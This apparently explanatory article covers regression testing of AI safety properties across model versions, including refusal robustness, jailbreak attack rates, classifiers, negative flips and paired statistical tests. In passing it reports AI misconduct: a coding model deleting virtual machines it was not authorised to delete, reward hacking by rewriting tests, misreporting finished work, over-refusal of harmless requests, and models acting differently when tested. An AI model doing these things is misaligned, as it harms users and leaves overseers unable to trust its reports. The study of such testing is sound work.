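# Regression testing of misuse safeguards and alignment properties across AI model versions

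## How safeguards and behaviour pass from one AI model to the next

In software engineering, regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has broken. AI developers now have reason to do the same for safety, because they replace their models so often. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with others in between. Each model version is a distinct set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. A regression is the full or partial loss of a property that the version's predecessor, the model it replaces, had.

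Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and testers have tried several hundred ways round the refusal without success. Six months later the developer trains a successor by the same recipe, with the same kinds of data, the same examples of good refusals and the same written policy. Training has to produce the refusal again from these materials, so the earlier test results may not hold for the successor. Someone must decide whether to repeat the several hundred attempts. Skipping them can look reasonable, because nobody set out to change how the model treats viruses and such testing takes a lot of computing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one specialised chip) on automated searches for attacks against that release.

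### What a new version takes over

A commercial model has several layers of protection, some in the model and some around it. OpenAI describes its layers in enough detail to show how much of each carries over to a new version.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. The resulting base model holds most of the final model's knowledge. Developers reuse the pre-training pipeline from one model to the next, including filters that remove personal information and some harmful material. A minor release may also keep its predecessor's base model, while a new generation usually gets new weights and a new mixture of documents. That mixture can itself be a safety measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better conduct partly to changes in the composition of its pre-training data.

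The next stages are supervised training, in which the model imitates written examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that a grader scores well. Developers can reuse the examples, graders and practice tasks from earlier models, and they add to them. But the new model has to learn every refusal from the beginning unless its training starts from the old weights. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added biology data in areas where earlier models had misjudged what to refuse and what to answer. For Astra, it added practice environments that teach the model to use tools safely as well as give safe answers, and it strengthened the training against automated attackers.

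The refusal policy is a document, so a developer can reuse it word for word for the next model. The same is true of the threat model behind it, which describes who might misuse the model and by what steps. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI largely kept the biological threat model of GPT-5 and the cyber threat model of GPT-5.3 Codex. The refusal boundary, the line between the requests a model answers and those it declines, can't be copied this way because it exists only in that model's behaviour. Astra has more than one boundary, because OpenAI trained in a stricter cyber boundary that it can switch on for accounts that look risky. Anyone comparing Astra's refusals with its predecessor's therefore has to specify which boundary they mean.

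Outside the model there are classifiers, separate systems that label inputs or outputs as harmful and can block an answer that the model itself would have given. OpenAI's monitor works in two tiers. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model, trained to reason about policy, decides which responses to block. Some of the fast classifiers are updated copies of the ones that guarded GPT-5.5 and earlier models. With GPT-5.6 OpenAI also introduced activation classifiers, which read the model's internal states instead of its text and can pause an answer halfway. Because those internal patterns differ between models, OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one, and only the design carries over. (Text classifiers avoid that particular problem, though they too depend on the model they guard.)

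Account monitoring is the safeguard furthest from the model's weights, and it changes least between versions. Accounts that pass certain risk thresholds go to automated and sometimes human review, and OpenAI can restrict or ban them. Its descriptions of this layer for GPT-5.6 and Astra are nearly identical. Review still depends on flags from the monitors, however, so a classifier that works poorly with the new model would send fewer accounts to review. With Astra, OpenAI also took a monitor it had first run internally and extended it to outside users. This monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for things the user never authorised.

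### Why the same recipe can give a different model

Training depends partly on a random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained five copies of each model, changing only the seed, and scored how often the copies complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. That model had been trained further on harmless data, and the gap may not be the same size in a commercial system. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained the same way are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help it was trained to refuse. According to the paper, earlier work had compared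 refusal within one training run or between quite different models, but never between runs that used the same data recipe. The direct evidence is therefore recent and limited.

Real successors differ by much more than a random seed. In September 2026 OpenAI released two cheaper relatives of Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had the same types of data and training as Astra and the safeguards already in use for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, with the outer safeguards off, OpenAI found that Astra withheld unsafe help 97.3% of the time, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. On cyber prompts the figures were 91.5%, 79.8% and 87.5%, so Luna scored higher than Sol. Some of Astra's resistance to jailbreaks did carry over, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.8% on the same biology prompts and 59.0% on the cyber prompts. But neither Astra's biology score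 nor Luna's own cyber score would have predicted Luna's biology score. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

More reinforcement learning and longer tasks also change how a model behaves. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on internal coding work, the newer model more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines. It could not find them and ran the clean-up on three others. OpenAI suspects that part of the cause is the newer model's greater persistence, which also makes it useful on long jobs.

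A safeguard can also move between layers, such as from the prompt to the model's training. Earlier OpenAI models relied partly on cautionary prompt instructions to avoid overwriting users' files. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI removed the extra instructions and trained the model to be cautious instead. The score for avoiding overwrites fell from 0.88 to 0.83, while a combined score that also required correct work stayed at 0.44. A list of safeguards would show file protection in both versions but not the drop in the score for avoiding overwrites.

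Greater capability matters even when behaviour stays the same. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that a model may look safe only because it lacks the knowledge to do harm. Its refusals then provide little protection, and a good safety record doesn't prove that they would hold in a more knowledgeable successor. The paper proposes reporting both what the model can do before any safety measures are applied and how well those measures then withstand attack.

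### The inheritance argument

A developer who decides against retesting relies on an argument, usually an unstated one. Written out, it runs:

1. The old model was acceptably safe.
2. The new model has the same safeguards.
3. The new model differs from the old one only in ways that do not matter for safety.
4. So the new model is acceptably safe.

Premise 3, that the differences between the old and new models do not matter, is the one that testing must support. The old model already has a safety record, and a developer can check its own configuration to see whether the safeguards are the same, provided it is clear whether "same" means the same design or the same trained component. But only the new model's behaviour can show whether the differences matter. People making this argument also tend to switch between the two meanings of "same" without noticing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*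 (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the approach to mitigation as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This refers to the design, and OpenAI still tested the new models rather than relying on that similarity.

The best evidence that refusal behaviour passes from one model version to the next comes from *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 models with publicly available weights. Models in the same family had similar refusal habits. On a set of prompts about demographic groups, for example, needless refusals went from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one version represents its lineage reasonably well as long as the aims of post-training stay stable, but their data cannot establish whether those aims will stay stable in future generations. With so few generations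 per family, their statistical test of the pattern also fell short of the usual significance threshold.

Results are less reassuring when professionals write the attack prompts. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to four models and later to their successors, and had people rate the harm in each response. The share of text prompts that drew harmful content rose from 4.3% with GPT-4o to 26.2% with GPT-5. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, it rose from under 3% in version 3.5 to about 20% in version 4.5. Mistral's Pixtral improved, and Alibaba's Qwen hardly changed. The paper reports overall rises of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which are smaller than these rates imply, so I would trust the direction of the changes more than their size.

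These findings can both be true. Al Hasan and Biswas compared generations on a standard set of hateful prompts, whereas 26 professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote the prompts for Ford and colleagues. A model family's everyday refusal behaviour may stay the same while its resistance to determined attackers changes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that, under automated attack, robustness rose from one Claude version to the next and then lost most of that gain in a minor update. It concludes that inheriting the last release's assessment is "not safe practice".

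### What testers compare

Refusal robustness is how reliably the trained model keeps refusing under attack. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the forbidden help, though some developers instead report the share that the model withstands. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the model withstands all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 100 attempts, that is about 37% if *p* is 1% and about 13% if *p* is 2%. A loss of robustness that would be hard to see in single attempts becomes obvious over repeated ones, which is why OpenAI also reports a worst-case score that counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks.

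A model could score perfectly on robustness by refusing everything, so testers also measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas define the over-refusal rate as the probability of a refusal given a benign prompt, and the harmful-compliance rate as the probability of an unsafe answer given a toxic one. Across their 21 models the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of benign prompts and still answered 11.70% of toxic ones harmfully. OpenAI's biology scores show why a comparison between versions needs both measures:

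| Biology requests (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk: safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use: safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign: no over-refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.6 Sol regressed slightly on safety but refused far fewer harmless requests than its predecessor. Astra was safer than both earlier models but regressed slightly on helpfulness, refusing slightly more harmless requests than Sol.

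The main score for classifiers is recall, the share of harmful items that the system catches. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the GPT-5.6 monitor caught 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Recall should be reported with a false-alarm rate, just as robustness should be reported with an over-refusal rate. OpenAI runs its refusal tests with the classifiers off so that testers can assess each layer separately. Testing only the complete system could fail to show that a model had become worse at refusing if its filter had improved.

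A propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way when it could do otherwise. Examples of such behaviour are deceiving a user and reward hacking, which means satisfying a test or score without doing the intended task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes. Because no attacker is involved, testers set up situations that could prompt the behaviour and count how often it occurs. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and recorded whether the model answered anyway. A second method, deployment simulation, starts from real conversations with the previous model. The new model rewrites the final turn, and an automated judge labels the result. By that method, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT conversations, but it overstepped more in coding. A propensity score therefore depends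 on the setting as well as the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### How a system card makes the comparison

Most of these figures reach the public through system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards. A card typically lists the new model and its predecessors in separate columns, and it can record losses as well as gains. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary that accompanied Astra's card, reports better resistance to jailbreaks, but also that overseers can learn less about misconduct from Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

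OpenAI takes the older models' scores in these columns from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it launched. It also revises policies, graders and test sets between system cards, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. For GPT-5.6, it merged its tests for hate and harassment, so the old and new "hate" scores come from different tests.

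The choice of test items can cause a less visible problem. OpenAI built its main benchmark of difficult conversations from cases that its existing models handled badly, and its fixed jailbreak set from attacks designed to beat past GPT models. That choice partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on those jailbreaks, as OpenAI points out. Such a set is good for checking whether a developer has fixed known weaknesses, but poorly suited to finding new ones, because it contains few requests that the predecessor handled well and the successor might get wrong. To find new weaknesses, the developer needs a regression suite, a fixed collection of tests that it runs on every new version, including tests that earlier versions passed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one part of such a suite, which repeatedly tests jailbreaks from earlier periods to make sure that the defences still cover them.

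## Regression testing in software, and what changes when the program is a language model

Regression suites come from ordinary programming. When programmers fix a bug, they save the input that exposed it and the correct output as a test, which they rerun after every later change.

*Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2007) gives the example of a small program that classifies triangles and calculates their areas. For equilateral triangles, one line doubles the side length instead of squaring it. The program still returns the right area, 1.73, for sides of 2, because doubling and squaring 2 both give 4. For sides of 3, it returns 2.60 instead of 3.90. After a programmer corrects the line, the test "3, 3, 3 gives 3.90" stays in the suite permanently, so that it fails if someone later restores the old line by accident.

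### How programmers limit the retesting

The simplest policy, called retest-all, is to rerun every test, but this takes more time and computation as the suite grows. Lou and colleagues report in a survey that Google runs more than 100 million tests a day. Yoo and Harman describe three ways to reduce this work. Minimisation removes redundant tests, and selection chooses those relevant to the latest change. Prioritisation keeps all the tests but orders them to find faults early, in case testing has to stop partway.

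Selection depends on knowing which code each test runs. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, set out the reasoning under three conditions: the old program passed every test, testers can recognise tests that no longer apply, and nothing except the code has changed. Any test whose output changes then reveals a fault, and an output can change only if the test runs code that someone has altered, added or deleted. In symbols:

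tests that reveal a fault = tests whose output changes ⊆ tests that run changed code ⊆ whole suite

In the triangle program, only equilateral triangles reach the faulty line, so after repairing that line the programmer can skip the test with sides 5, 4 and 3. Engineers call a selection method "safe" if it never leaves out a test that runs changed code. Greca, Miranda and Bertolino (2023), in *State of Practical Applicability of Regression Testing Research*, found that few of the published methods for making retesting more efficient have reached industrial practice, so many software firms use cruder ones.

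Change impact analysis is used to estimate which other parts of a program a change might affect. Programmers trace the dependencies between parts to produce an estimated impact set, which they can later compare with the parts the change actually affected. *A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2012) gives two measures of the estimate. Precision is the share of the estimated set that the change actually affected, and recall is the share of the affected parts that the estimate included. Low recall is the more dangerous error because it leaves affected parts unexamined.

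After testing, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users in a staged release, watches for errors, and then either widens the release or rolls back to the previous version.

### Why selection fails for a language model

A language model has nothing like the line that only equilateral triangles reach. When training alters the weights, every prompt runs through altered weights, so the set of tests that run changed code is the whole suite. Safe selection becomes retest-all. Rothermel and Harrold's conditions fail as well, since no model passes all its safety tests and its outputs vary even when nothing has changed. (They already named nondeterminism as a difficulty in 1996, for ordinary programs.)

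Retesting only the prompts on which the old version was uncertain can miss most of the errors an update introduces. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested models that labelled comments as toxic or harmless, and estimated a model's confidence by running the same input 20 times. In 63.8% of the cases where an update turned a right answer into a wrong one, the answer did not vary at all across the repeated runs.

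Test selection still has some use when the change is outside the model's weights. In OpenAI's two-tier monitor, a change to the slower model alone can't affect conversations that the fast classifier doesn't pass to it, so testers can leave those conversations out.

Impact analysis also becomes guesswork. A developer can list what it altered, such as the data mixture, graders or instructions, and predict which behaviours will change. But it has no dependency map to trace, and it can't calculate the recall of its prediction because the real effects include behaviours that nobody tested. In Ma and colleagues' study, updating from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy at detecting toxicity by 11.8 percentage points on general internet comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on discussions from the programming site GitHub. A developer who tested only the general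 comments would have recorded an improvement.

Test prioritisation carries over best to language models, because its only assumption is that testing may have to stop early. A developer can first test for the most severe harms, past failures and whatever the new training was meant to change. It should also test a random sample of everything else, because those priorities won't include side effects it didn't expect.

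Yoo and Harman call a test obsolete when a change of specification makes its expected output wrong. For a chatbot, the specification includes the refusal policy. If the developer decides that the model should now answer a class of textbook biology questions, a test whose expected output is a refusal will fail even though the model hasn't regressed, and the developer has to relabel it. Relabelling can also easily hide a real regression, so the developer should record the reason for it next to the old result.

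Staged release gives weaker protection against misuse than against crashes. Suppose a new version gives seriously harmful help once in 100,000 conversations. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, and a monitor might miss one if it did occur. Rolling back stops further harm but can't take back instructions that a user has already copied. It also restores any faults that the new version had fixed.

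### Judging answers that have no single correct form

The triangle test compares the output with one stored number, 3.90. A harmful request, however, has thousands of acceptable refusals, and the model may give a different one each time. Part of this variation is deliberate, because developers set a "temperature" that controls how random the choice of each word is. But Ma and colleagues point out that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero. Engineers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on the next though the program hasn't changed. By that standard nearly every test of a language model is flaky, so the useful result is the pass rate over many runs.

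Testers can measure the ordinary variation by running one version against itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this with opinion-poll questions. Two runs of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed. The update therefore did far more than randomness can explain. (Smaller gaps call for paired statistics.)

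A person or a program must also decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. Chen and colleagues labelled the answers to their sensitive questions by hand because they found automatic labelling too difficult. Large suites need an automated judge, usually another language model, and the developer may update that too. Suppose two versions each give 50 harmful answers to 1,000 attacks. If the judge used for the older version detects 40 of them, the measured rate is 4.0%. If a better judge is used for the newer version and detects 48, the rate appears to rise to 4.8%, although the model is no worse. Developers can avoid this error by keeping the old version's answers and scoring both sets with the same judge.

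Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate, because a new model version may write differently. In March 2023 GPT-4 explained its refusals in a paragraph, but by June it often produced a single apologetic sentence. A judge checked only against the long refusals might misread the short ones. Developers therefore need to recheck the judge against human labels for each new version.

A published test can also leak into training, because the next model may learn from a web page that contains both the question and the answer. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this in their programming test by using the 50 newest easy problems on LeetCode, a site for coding exercises. Developers may deliberately train on known jailbreaks, which is a sensible defence, but those jailbreaks then no longer measure the model's general resistance. Correcting the triangle program's faulty line fixes the area of every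 equilateral triangle, whereas a model that has learned to refuse 300 known jailbreaks may still comply with a new one.

### Negative flips: the same average, different failures

A negative flip is a single test that the predecessor passed and the new version fails. A positive flip is the reverse. The average score moves only by the difference between the two:

new score − old score = share of positive flips − share of negative flips

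Large numbers of each can cancel out. The invented figures below describe two versions of a chatbot that both handle 90% of requests correctly.

| 100 requests from each group | Old version correct | New version correct | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry teachers | 90 | 98 | 1 | 9 |
| Programmers | 90 | 92 | 3 | 5 |
| People writing in Hindi | 90 | 80 | 14 | 4 |
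| Total of 300 | 270 | 270 | 18 | 18 |

Someone who reads only the bottom line would conclude that nothing had changed, while the failure rate for people writing in Hindi had doubled.

Real updates can change more answers than the shift in overall accuracy suggests. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. In Ma and colleagues' study, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong across the updates. Even when an update raised overall accuracy, it lost at least one previously correct answer in 87.9% of cases. On the GitHub discussions, 90% of the losses were toxic threads, which made up only 42.5% of the set, and severe toxicity was over-represented among them. The older model had flagged these threads and the newer one let them through, which for a moderator is a safety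 failure.

Concern about such flips predates chatbots. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied people who make decisions with a model's help. For example, a doctor learns which of the system's readings to trust and which to double-check. An update that makes fewer errors overall can still make the team's decisions worse if it introduces new errors in cases the doctor has stopped checking. Ordinary training didn't produce compatible updates in any of the three high-stakes fields they examined. They proposed retraining with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets a developer choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

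Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, developed a related method for image classifiers. The new model learns partly by imitating the old one, a technique called distillation, with more weight on the images that the old model classified correctly. This is meant to preserve the old model's successes without copying its mistakes. Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips further, without losing accuracy, by using a group of models as the reference instead of a single one.

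The same principle would preserve the refusals that the old version got right and let the developer correct needless ones. This is harder than with images, which usually have one correct label, because the developer of a chatbot would first need a reliable way to judge which old refusals were right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to attacks with the "robustness negative flip", in which an update makes the model lose its resistance to attack on a particular input. The equivalent for a chatbot is a jailbreak that fails on the old version but works on the new one.

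### The 2023 studies of drifting models

Most companies that build on a language model reach it through an API, an interface that sends prompts to the developer's servers. The developer can replace the model without changing the model's name, as OpenAI had done twice with "gpt-3.5-turbo" by November 2023. To measure the effects of such updates, Chen and colleagues gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts in eight kinds of task, with the temperature set low.

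The arithmetic result drew the most attention. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also seemed to get much worse at generating code. The share of its programs that ran directly and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had measured behaviour and not capability. The newer GPT-4 had begun to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which stopped the automatic checker from running them. The objection was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in a later revision of their paper, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The original drop came from the change of format, which would still break any product that fed the output straight into another program. The newer version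 had also become worse at following the prompt's instruction to give only code.

The dispute about primes is harder to settle. Every number in the first version of the study was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and concluded that all four models were mostly guessing, with GPT-4 having switched its usual guess from "prime" to "composite". Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the March version still scored 84.0% overall. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most random composites have an easy factor such as 2 or 5, which the March version could spot. It may well have had no reliable way to identify the others, in which case the size of the "regression"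 depends on which numbers the testers pick.

The safety results received less attention. Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, then asked each one both on its own and inside a popular jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story.

| Share of sensitive questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
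| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 became safer on both measures. GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of the plain questions in June, and the jailbreak worked on it almost every time in both months. But the jailbreak was the most upvoted one on a public website, so OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against it. This test doesn't show how the two versions would have fared against a new jailbreak.

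Ma and colleagues studied the problem from the perspective of companies that depend on such models. They compared five GPT-3.5 models released between March 2022 and September 2023, treating each of the ten possible pairs as an update and testing four prompt wordings on two sets of comments. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons, usually by more than five points. Some pairs skip intermediate releases, so this figure isn't the risk of a typical single update. Accuracy is also a poor measure on one of the sets, where 959 of the 1,000 comments were harmless, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been more accurate than all the models. Ma and colleagues report a similar pattern on F1, a score that accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms.

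Their more lasting finding is that the measured effect of an update can depend on the prompt's wording. In 55% of the updates, accuracy rose with some prompts and fell with others. When gpt-3.5-turbo moved from its March to its June 2023 version, accuracy on general comments fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt and rose by about 4 points with a prompt that included two worked examples. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have reported either a clear drop or a clear gain.

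Some monitoring in 2023 found smaller changes. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers on 21 benchmarks daily and monthly, and according to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it reported were below 5%. Zou himself told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses the problem that Yan and colleagues defined. For safety, the closest follow-up to the 2023 studies is Ford and colleagues' 2026 comparison of four models with their successors. It used human raters, which avoids the problem of a changing automated judge.

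### What a usable suite contains

A regression suite has to separate changes in the model from changes in the test. Testers should first pin the model version by calling a dated version instead of a general name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo". They should also record the temperature, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and which classifiers were on. They need to save the complete answers because providers withdraw old versions. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested were already due for withdrawal in 2024.

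The prompts also stay fixed, and each test uses several wordings so that a quirk of one wording isn't mistaken for a change in safety. Fixed prompts can favour the version they were written for, so testers can add a second set tuned to the new version and report its results separately. Ma and colleagues recommend setting pass marks for slices, or groups of similar cases such as severe abuse or a particular language, because single answers flip too often to be useful warnings and the overall average hides too much.

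A frozen judge scores answers from the old and new model versions together. People label a sample of answers from each version, including some that the judge passed as safe. If the judge's error rate differs between versions, the comparison needs correcting. To switch to a better judge, the developer can run the old and new judges together for one release and rescore the saved answers with the new one.

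Part of the test suite has to stay private and out of the training data, preferably held by someone other than the team that trains the model. Test items become less useful as people learn of them, and have to be replaced. If testers run the replacements on both the previous version and the new one, they can tell whether a lower score comes from harder questions or a weaker model.

The last component is the log of past failures, which descends directly from the triangle test. Each entry records the prompt, the version that failed, the settings, the harm and the attempted repair. Testers rerun each entry many times on every new version and don't close it after a single pass, because the model may fail on the next attempt. They should never average the log's score with the score on the private tests, because the developer has already tried to fix everything in the log.

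## How to tell a real regression from chance variation

Once a suite has scored two versions on the same prompts, someone has to decide whether the difference between them is more than luck. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 jailbreak prompts on each version, once per prompt. The old model gives forbidden help on 20 of them and the new model on 32, so the failure rate rises from 2.0% to 3.2%. Matched prompt by prompt, these invented results look like this:

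| | New model withstands | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model withstands | 960 | 20 | 980 |
| Old model fails | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 968 | 32 | 1,000 |

### Counting the prompts that changed

An unpaired test treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. If both versions failed at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be the average, 2.6%. The gap between two separate samples of 1,000 prompts would then have a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 0.71 percentage points. The observed rise of 1.2 points is 1.69 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. This probability, called the p-value, is above the conventional 5% cutoff for statistical significance, so the unpaired test finds no significant change.

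But both versions faced the same prompts, and the unpaired test ignores this. The 960 prompts that both withstood and the 12 that defeated both provide no evidence about which version is weaker. Only the other 28 do, of which 20 are negative flips and 8 went the other way. If the versions were equally robust, each of the 28 would be as likely to land on one side as on the other, like a tossed coin. A fair coin tossed 28 times splits 20 to 8, or more unevenly, about 3.6% of the time:

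p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036

Here C(28,k) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* heads in 28 flips. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test, after Quinn McNemar, who published a 1947 paper on comparing proportions measured on the same people. The rise in failures is statistically significant by this test.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the test on language models that engineers have compressed to run more efficiently. They look only for losses, so they count only one tail of the coin-toss distribution. Doing the same in the jailbreak example would halve the p-value to 0.018. They also calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is when two versions each score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the questions. In the jailbreak example the factor is only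 about 1.3, but that is enough to change the conclusion.

The exact test is rather conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, examined 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and found that the test gave a false alarm only 2% of the time on average, when the limit was 5%. They recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's *p*-value and gives 0.024 here. Any of these tests is defensible if the tester picks one before seeing the results.

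A p-value doesn't show how large the loss is. For that the tester needs a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. With *b* negative flips, *c* positive flips and *n* prompts, the standard error of the paired difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(28 − 0.144) / 1,000 ≈ 0.53 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.2, from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. The new model is probably worse, but the increase could be trivial or could more than double the failure rate. Readers with only the two published rates, 2.0% and 3.2%, can't calculate this interval because it depends on the 20 and the 8. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish the paired differences and their standard errors along with the scores.

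Because only flips count, prompts that never flip in repeated runs of the old model can be dropped when testing a compressed version, since compression changes a model only slightly. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 that never changed between right and wrong. They could discard these, almost half the set, and still keep 86% to 89% of the flips that compression caused. Dropping such prompts is risky for a retrained successor, because Ma and colleagues found that most new errors after an update fell on inputs where the old model's answer had never varied.

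### How much an unchanged model varies

The tester should first run the old model twice and compare the answers, as Chen and colleagues did with their opinion-poll questions. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same run of a small Llama model with the temperature at zero, 1.3% of the scored answers flipped. When they changed only the hardware or the serving software, 2.4% to 2.8% flipped. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change an answer.

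The 28 flips in the jailbreak example are 2.8% of the prompts, so their number alone is no cause for alarm. The evidence of a regression is their uneven split, 20 to 8. Two of the compressed models in Kübler and colleagues' study show why the split matters. Both flipped about 9% of answers, but in one the flips cancelled out, while the other lost 0.79 points of accuracy, a drop that chance would produce about once in 60,000 tests.

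Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, builds this self-comparison into the method. Every model answered each question twice, and 180 of the questions were about whether it would take more resources or access than a task needed. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is the 5% rate expected of a sound test. If self-comparisons produce significant differences more often than that, something in the set-up has changed between runs, such as the judge or the server settings.

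Self-comparison also helps show how small a change the suite can detect. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only drops of 11 to 23 points in the refusal rate. A suite that size would almost certainly miss the 1.2-point rise in the example.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4% with one answer per question and 1% to 2% with averaging. Averaging removes the randomness in the answers but not the chance variation from the testers' choice of questions, which only more questions can reduce.

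More questions help less if they are near copies of one another. Jailbreak suites often combine a few harmful requests with many disguises, so 1,000 prompts might come from only 50 requests. If one request is a weak spot for the new model, all its variants may fail together, and the coin-toss calculation wrongly treats them as independent. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, standard errors that allow for such clusters can be more than three times the usual ones. Tripling the standard error in the example would widen the interval to between −1.9 and 4.3 points, and the finding would no longer be significant. Kaplan's remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when calculating the interval. The tester should still look at the clusters, since 20 new failures from a single disguise may be strong evidence that the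 disguise can be exploited, even if they are weak evidence of a general decline.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

If the developer had used only 250 prompts and the flips had fallen in proportion, to 5 negative and 2 positive, the failure rate would still have risen by 1.2 points, but the exact p-value would be 0.45. The confidence interval would run from 0.9 points better to 3.3 points worse, so the test could not rule out a small improvement or a much larger regression. A developer who releases a model whenever a test finds no significant harm can therefore pass by using fewer prompts.

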